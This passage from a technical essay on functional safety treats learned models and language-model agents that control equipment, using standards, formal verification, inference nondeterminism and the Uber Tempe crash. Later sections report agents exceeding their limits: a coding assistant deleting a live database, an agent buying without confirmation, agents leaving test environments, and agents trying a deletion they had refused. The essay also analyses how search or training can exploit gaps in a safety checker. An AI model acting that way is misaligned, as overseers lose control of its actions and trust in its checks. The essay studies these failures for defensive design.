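The December 2025 guidance on industrial control systems from CISA and its partners supports the same conclusion for language models. It uses "safety" to mean physical safety, formally called functional safety, so its advice on safety decisions covers functions like the tank's cut-off. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal, quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, reads the guidance as urging caution about "LLM-first approaches" to such decisions. He argues that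 unpredictability and limited explainability create an unacceptable risk when human safety depends on the answer.

That is a good reason not to let the tank's language model decide when to cut the power, especially since a thermometer can do it. It is a weaker reason not to use a network that only detects people, because engineers can test the network on that one task and then freeze it.

Excluding the network also limits the warehouse robot, which must then either stop for every pallet or work behind a fence. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods, built for structured surroundings, stop working once robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Agility, which makes a humanoid robot, is building its system for detecting people on NVIDIA's hardware and software. NVIDIA sells these products and says it also convenes the work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, so it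 has an interest in what the standards allow. Even so, if a robot works among people and no other sensor can recognise them, a ban on learned detection may leave them with less protection.

### Admission with extra requirements

Those who would allow learned models to perform safety functions want evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, in addition to the usual evidence about software. According to BSI, the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The proposal for TS 22440 is a response to that gap.

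Carmakers already have a document of this kind, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, which correspond to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

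ISO concedes that it cannot set detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many applications and changes too fast, so each project has to make its own assurance argument. The document sets out what that argument needs, including a safety analysis of the data sets, tests of the AI component, and monitoring on the road. A carmaker that retrains the model has to validate and approve it again. This approach is sensible for an immature technology, but two assessors could accept very different amounts of evidence.

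AMLAS, a method by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, sets out how to build a safety argument for a learned model. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In one example, a car must stop if a pedestrian is on a crossing. The developers turn this into a requirement that the network identify pedestrians in their correct position when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. They then refine the requirement into measurable limits, for instance that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent too large in any dimension. A tester can check each limit, but showing that the limits together make the car stop in time requires separate evidence.

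In aviation, the European regulator EASA calls the corresponding evidence "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have been preparing ARP6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI, which Egawa and Mariani list under its earlier number, AS6983. These documents would help fill the gap that Fenn and colleagues found when they looked for an agreed way to assure learned components. The documents set out how to develop a component, but following them does not produce a failure rate.

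### A learned channel beside a conventional one

A middle position allows a learned model to perform a safety function only if a conventional channel also protects people. The design patterns in the draft of TR 5469 tend toward this position. Egawa and Mariani use voting among learned models only where there is neither a conventional backup nor a supervisor with fixed limits.

How the two channels combine decides what the network has to prove. Suppose the warehouse robot has both a laser scanner and the network.

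| Arrangement | If the network overlooks a person | What the network's role amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel can stop the robot | The scanner still stops it | Additional protection, close to usage level C |
| The network can cancel the scanner's stop when it sees a pallet | The robot drives on | Full responsibility for safety, level A1 |

With the first arrangement, the designers can claim the scanner's integrity level and treat any protection from the network as extra. But the robot then stops for every pallet, which the network was supposed to prevent. The second arrangement prevents those stops but loses the scanner's protection. It still looks redundant on a diagram because it has two sensors and two channels, so an assessor has to check which channel can overrule the other.

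A third arrangement avoids the choice. Whenever the scanner detects anything nearby, a conventional program limits the robot to a speed at which contact would not injure anyone. The robot can still approach a pallet slowly, and the network can only add stops. The work takes longer, and the arrangement is unsuitable if even slow contact is dangerous, for example because the robot carries a blade or a hot load. Because no conventional channel can distinguish the person from the pallet, designers must then choose again between letting the network perform the safety function and keeping people away from the robot.

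A human supervisor is a doubtful substitute for the conventional channel. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, does not understand why the car is driving so cautiously, and creates the danger by taking control.

Two different networks are not an obvious substitute either, because learned models often make the same mistakes. Egawa and Mariani list many ways to make the models more diverse, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. For the robot, using different sensors is the most convincing option. Lighting that makes a crouching person hard to see affects a second network using the same images, but not a thermal camera.

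### What a proof about a network can cover

Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the millions of test encounters. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its very large lookup table of advice in far less memory. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

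*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, among other properties, that these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. The proof covers every combination of inputs in that range and held for all 42 networks to which the property applied. For some other properties, the paper's verification program found inputs on which a network violated the property, and in a few cases it ran out of time.

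The difficulty lies in the number of cases. Each network has 300 artificial neurons, and each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Checking every combination separately would mean examining

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases

*Reluplex* avoids most case splits by dividing a neuron into its two cases only when the calculation requires it. Even so, the networks were tiny, with about 13,000 weights each.

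Newer programs can handle much larger networks, though the properties they check are weaker. By 2022, the benchmarks in the annual verification competition VNN-COMP included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. A typical property for an image classifier is that its answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly, whereas the ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters between aircraft. Large language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16, and nobody has proved a property as broad as the ACAS Xu one for any of them.

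To prove that the warehouse robot's network never overlooks a person, engineers would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a person. The lack of such a formula is the main obstacle, and a faster program would not remove it. If engineers had the formula, they could use it instead of the network. They can prove narrower properties, for instance that a slight change in brightness does not make the network miss a person it has recognised in a given image. Such a proof does not cover other images or people the network never recognised.

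Ladkin's distinction between precise and vague domains explains the difference. The positions of two aircraft are precise, so engineers can write down the property to be proved. But in ACAS Xu, a lookup table could already do the learned model's job. Proofs therefore work best where a conventional alternative is most likely to exist. For recognising people, where no such alternative exists, the evidence will have to come mostly from testing and operating records.

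### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union must follow Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. It has special rules for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether manufacturers sell them separately or build them into a machine.

A manufacturer cannot certify such a component alone, even if it follows harmonised standards. It has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample of the type, approve and audit the manufacturer's full quality system, or verify each unit.

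The regulation also sets design requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

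The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. A conventional checker is well suited to enforcing the requirement that the machine stay within a movement space, since it can apply a fixed limit on position or speed whatever the model has learned.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the special rules apply to the warehouse robot's network. If the manufacturer freezes the network before sale, it might argue that the rules do not apply because the network's behaviour no longer evolves. An authority could answer that the behaviour was still learned, not programmed. Involving a notified body would be the cautious choice.

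If the network keeps learning in the warehouse, the special rules clearly apply, and the manufacturer must submit it to a notified body for assessment. The notified body would then have to judge a component at usage level A1 that learns during operation, and TR 5469 offers no method for that combination.

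## Where the assumptions about deterministic components fail

Most of the designs described so far keep the learned model out of the safety function and rely on a checker written in ordinary code. A supplier could argue that the tank is safe whatever the model does, because the checker is deterministic and verified. This argument is attractive because it requires no evidence about the model, but it depends on assumptions about the sensors, the wiring and the model's usual behavior that can be false even if the checker works exactly as verified.

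### Four meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers use the word loosely for four properties that do not always occur together.

| Property | The tank's checker | A frozen neural network | A language-model agent on a shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: the same input and internal state always give the same output | Yes | Usually | Only without random sampling |
| Repeatable: an engineer can run the same case again and get the same result | Yes | On the same hardware and software | Rarely |
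| Predictable: an engineer can tell in advance how it will respond to a new case | Yes | Often not | Often not |
| Analysable: an engineer can work out from its structure what it does over a whole range of inputs | Yes | Only for small networks or narrow properties | No |

A frozen network can be deterministic and still behave in ways its designers don't expect. For example, it might propose 20 percent heater power at 88.0 °C and 80 percent at 88.1 °C. Both results are repeatable, but testing at 88.0 °C would not reveal the jump at 88.1 °C.

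The tank's power switch has the opposite combination of properties. Its timing is not repeatable, since it may open in 3 seconds today and 4 seconds tomorrow, but the threshold calculation needs only an upper limit, and the designers know that the switch never takes longer than 5 seconds.

Safety standards depend mainly on engineers being able to analyse the software. Ladkin observes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal structure cannot be analysed, and that statistical evaluation of such software is still controversial. Ordinary verification mostly suits AI programs built from explicit logical rules, but it does not suit neural networks, even those whose arithmetic is deterministic.

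### Why a language model is hard to repeat

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. If developers set a sampling parameter called temperature to zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Identical prompts should then give identical answers, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

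Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The answers vary because the server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, and if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one the model picks. Rounding alone would not make the answers vary, because a graphics processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still vary for a user whose request lands in a different batch each time. Some models also send each token through only a few of their parts, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other people's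 requests can then affect which parts process it.

A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of answers requested from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds that diverged at only a few token positions. On the tank, however, one token may be the only difference between "20 percent" and "80 percent".

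Engineers can fix this part of the problem by using programs whose results do not depend on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), such programs gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of a small model, and later work reduced the computing overhead to about 34 percent. The fix works only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. It also does not make an agent's inputs repeatable, because each request includes the agent's history so far. If the liquid reaches 88 °C twice in a day, the model receives a different prompt the second time.

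### Five runs of the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents vary in practice. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times with the temperature set to zero where possible. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so the variation in their results includes the effect of ordinary random sampling.

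One of the measures is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and calibrated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

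The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but carry them out in a different order. This would matter on the tank, where filling before heating is safe but the reverse order can leave the thermometer in air. Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random. They varied much more in how well they handled rephrased instructions, so a test with one wording of the production schedule is weak evidence of how an agent will handle another.

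The newest models broke far fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. On the general-assistant tasks, however, confidence had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, so a checker could not rely on a model's stated confidence to detect its mistakes.

None of the tasks involved equipment, and five runs are too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million proposals. The measurements give designers good reason to expect an agent's behavior to vary, but they do not provide a demand rate for the tank.

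### The premises of the argument

A variable model does not refute the supplier's sentence, which promises safety whatever the model does. The promise needs six premises:

1. The checker's inputs are true.
2. Unsafe proposals are as rare as the designers assumed.
3. Unsafe proposals do not fall into the checker's gaps more often than chance would put them there.
4. Every hazardous action passes through the checker.
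5. Nothing that the verification relied on has changed.
6. Answers arrive in time.

The argument also needs a safe state to switch to, which an aircraft in flight lacks, and rules that cover every hazard.

### True inputs and the Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software calculated. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when the software first detected the woman.

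| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
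| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor fault during the trip.

A formally verified collision check that used these predictions would not have helped, because for more than four seconds none of them put her in the car's path. By the NTSB's figures, the car could still have stopped in time at 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 52 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, even within the software's limits on hard and sudden braking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 40 metres and had only 23.

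The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

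The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the perception error, as the probable cause. A television show streaming on her phone had distracted her. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. But Uber was relying on the operator to catch this kind of software error.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command had priority, so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

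Both fixes apply more widely. The first, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, is for a perception component to pass on each label with the evidence for it and the time and place for which it holds. A label that changes several times in four seconds would then be a reason to slow down. The second is an independent sensor that works on a different principle, because a second learned model reading the same images could make the same errors as the first. An interlock prevents the AI from taking control while this independent protection is off.

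### When unsafe proposals become frequent

At the assumed rate of one unsafe proposal every two years, a checker that misses 0.002 of them just meets the tolerable rate of 0.001 overheating events a year. Suppose a new model makes one unsafe proposal a day instead:

365 proposals per year × 0.002 = 0.73 overheating events per year

The tank would then overheat about once every 16 months, 730 times as often as the designers intended, with no change to the checker.

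This multiplication is right if the 0.002 represents gaps in the rules, situations where the checker allows a command it should block. Each new unsafe proposal then has a separate chance of falling into a gap.

It is wrong for a hidden hardware fault, such as welded switch contacts. Suppose the switch accounts for the entire average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.002, and technicians test it once a year. By the formula PFDavg = λT ÷ 2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, the switch fails an average of 0.004 times a year. Each fault causes at most one overheating event, because the event reveals the fault and the staff repair it.

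| Unsafe proposals | Overheating events per year from gaps in the rules | Overheating events per year from a hidden switch fault |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 0.001 | About 0.001 |
| Six a year | 0.012 | About 0.003 |
| One a day | 0.73 | At most 0.004 |

The limit in the last column depends on somebody noticing the overheating. If the liquid passed 95 °C without boiling over and nobody checked the record, the tank could overheat every day until the next test. A strict hourly failure limit therefore addresses failures caused by worn parts, but not those caused by missing rules.

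Agents can also repeat themselves or attempt actions they have just refused. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested seven families of models at temperature zero. In one harmless task, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. In another task, agents refused in writing to delete a patient's record, then opened the database and tried to delete the record. The test had only four tasks and used models from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't measure how often current models fail in these ways.

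A model stuck in a loop could make 17,280 proposals a day for the tank. A deterministic checker gives the same answer to the same proposal in the same state, so exact repetition does not add another 0.002 chance. The chances accumulate when the temperature, the level or the proposed setting changes between attempts.

The best repair is to measure the demand rate during operation, which the checker can do by counting the commands it blocks. If the assumed rate of one unsafe proposal in two years were correct, the chance of three independent ones within a given month would be less than one in 80,000. The checker could therefore lock out the model after the third within a month. Yu and colleagues propose a similar forced stop for agents that repeat themselves. The count omits unsafe proposals that the checker misses, so the system also needs a separate temperature record.

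### Proposals that find the gaps

The figure of 0.002 also assumes that unsafe proposals fall into the gaps only by chance. A search can make that assumption false even if it isn't meant to cause harm.

Suppose a planning program asks the language model for many heating plans, discards those the checker blocks, and carries out the fastest of the rest. Unsafe plans tend to be fast because they use more heat. If n of the plans are unsafe and each has an independent 0.002 chance of passing, then

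probability that at least one unsafe plan passes = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

| Unsafe plans among the candidates | Probability that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

The planner will then probably choose the unsafe plan, since it is faster than the safe ones. A model that retries after each rejection does the same search one step at a time, and some of the laboratory systems described earlier work this way.

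Training can have a similar lasting effect. For example, a model can learn to propose high settings just after a restart because the checker wrongly passes them. If the supplier also penalises blocked commands, fewer commands will be blocked whether the model has become safer or has learned to use a gap in the checker, so the designers cannot tell from the number of blocked commands which has happened.

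People can cause the same selection when they compare models. Suppose two models each make ten unsafe proposals in a trial. The checker blocks all ten from the first model and eight from the second. A supplier who prefers fewer blocked commands will choose the second model, although the two proposals the checker missed would have overheated the tank. Rabanser and colleagues give a related warning about their own measures, that developers could optimise the scores without removing the underlying failures.

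The most complete repair is a rule that holds for every possible command. If the power switch opens at every reading of 91 °C or more, regardless of the command, no heater setting a program chooses can defeat it. Designers need to prove this for all commands instead of measuring a success rate over a sample. They can do so for a temperature limit, but not for a checker that is itself a learned model, such as a text filter, because nobody can list the cases it misses.

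Designers who cannot close every gap in the checker can make the gaps harder to find. They can limit the number of attempts and keep the checker's decisions out of the training data. They can keep a second, independent monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing between models, and investigate whenever it flags something the checker has passed. They can also search for gaps themselves before the model goes into service. If they find none, that is useful evidence that an equally strong or weaker search would also fail, but not that a stronger one would.

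### Paths around the checker

A checker has no effect on actions that do not reach it. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Rabanser and colleagues mention two earlier incidents with ordinary products. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An instruction or confirmation step is not a barrier if the agent can ignore it and still complete the action.

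It is safer for designers to trace paths backwards from the heater than to start from the model and list its tools, because that list covers only the tools they know about and can easily miss a path. The heater controller, a manual override, or a technician's laptop plugged into the service port can switch the heater on. The controller may accept settings from the checker, a stored recipe and a remote support account. If the agent can edit the recipe file, it can heat the tank without sending a command to the checker.

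The fix is to put the check at the last point all the paths share. Computer security engineers call this complete mediation. On the tank, that point is the power switch in the heater's supply line, which stops the heating whether the setting came from the model, the recipe file or the laptop.

To test whether the checker can be bypassed, the designers can disconnect it and try to heat the tank by every route they can think of. If the heater warms up, there is a path around the checker. The test covers only the heater, not the inlet valve or an agent's messages to an operator.

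### Changes after verification

A proof or test result applies to the system as it was when it was proved or tested. Some later changes, such as a new language model, are obvious, but others look too small to mention. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can significantly alter a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, in which a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. The same published model can also perform differently at two hosting companies. A supplier who moves the tank's model to another data centre may therefore alter its proposals without changing the model.

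The change does not have to involve software either. Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In the autumn of 2017, it gave both jobs to a single operator after introducing a simpler tablet for the recording, and the operator in the Tempe crash was working alone. The NTSB found that the switch to one operator increased the demands on that person and removed a layer of protection.

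An assumption can fail even if nobody changes the system. If the tank's thermometer was exact at first but deposits made it read 0.5 °C lower each year, it would use up its 1 °C error allowance in two years. After that, the 91 °C threshold would no longer guarantee that the tank stays within its 95 °C limit.

Repeating the whole verification after every change would be safest but very expensive. Zheng and colleagues suggest writing a contract for each component that states what the other components may assume about it. After an update, engineers check the new component against its contract. If it complies, they need not verify everything else again. On the tank, this would divide the work as follows.

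| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Proof of the checker, heating measurements | Demand rate, response times |
| Same model on a different server | Proof of the checker, heating measurements | Response times, and a comparison of proposals on recorded cases |
| Stronger heater | Proof that the program follows its rules | Heating rate, threshold |
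| Ageing thermometer | Proof that the program follows its rules | Calibration |
| Edited threshold | Heating measurements | Calculation of the threshold, tests of the checker |

The demand rate takes the most work to establish. The designers could run a new model in parallel for a month, recording its proposals without carrying them out. Even if none were unsafe, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of unsafe proposals is below about three a month, or 36 a year. They would still need the 38 million simulated proposals, or a safety argument that does not depend on the demand rate.

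A component that keeps learning has no fixed version to check. Ladkin describes an MD-11 airliner that NASA flew in the 1990s by engine thrust alone, as a backup for aircraft that lose their control surfaces. A neural network translated the pilot's normal inputs into thrust commands and kept adapting during the flight. Engineers verify such controllers by simulating very large numbers of cases, but each adaptation moves the network further from the one they simulated. Using a separate monitor to enforce a contract during operation works better, because the contract doesn't depend on which version of the network is running.

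### Answers that arrive too late

Suppose the language model receives a reading of 88 °C and takes 12 seconds to propose 80 percent power. If the heater is already at full power, the liquid has warmed by 2.4 °C by then, so the proposal is based on an outdated temperature. The converting program therefore rejects proposals older than 5 seconds, and the heater switches off if no fresh one arrives.

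Such delays will vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that the computing effort for the same task differed widely between runs, and that many models took more steps on harder tasks. A model may therefore answer slowest in an unusual situation, when the tank most needs a new setting. Programs that make a model's answers repeatable add further delay, so designers may have to choose between repeatable answers and fast ones.

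The checker's timing is more important, because the threshold calculation assumes that it reads the thermometer every 5 seconds. An average of a few milliseconds per check doesn't rule out rare long delays. If one check in a million came 5 seconds late, there would be about six late checks a year. The liquid could warm by an extra 1 °C during each delay, and could reach 96 °C if the delay came when the temperature was just below the threshold.

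Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a separate timer that the checker must reset in every cycle. If the timer runs out, it opens the power switch without involving the checker. The temperature calculation must include the watchdog's time limit. With a threshold of 91 °C and a limit of 5 seconds, the worst-case temperature stays at 95 °C, but a limit of 6 seconds would raise it to 95.2 °C. A threshold of 90 °C would allow a time limit of up to 10 seconds.

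A watchdog can't help if its check takes too long, and Zheng and colleagues note that some properties require too much computation to evaluate within the time a physical system allows. Designers then have to check something simpler and stricter, such as whether a car could stop before the nearest object.

Designers sometimes add a delay on purpose. When Uber's system recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it verified the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres during that second. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed the system to brake hard even when it could no longer prevent a collision. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.
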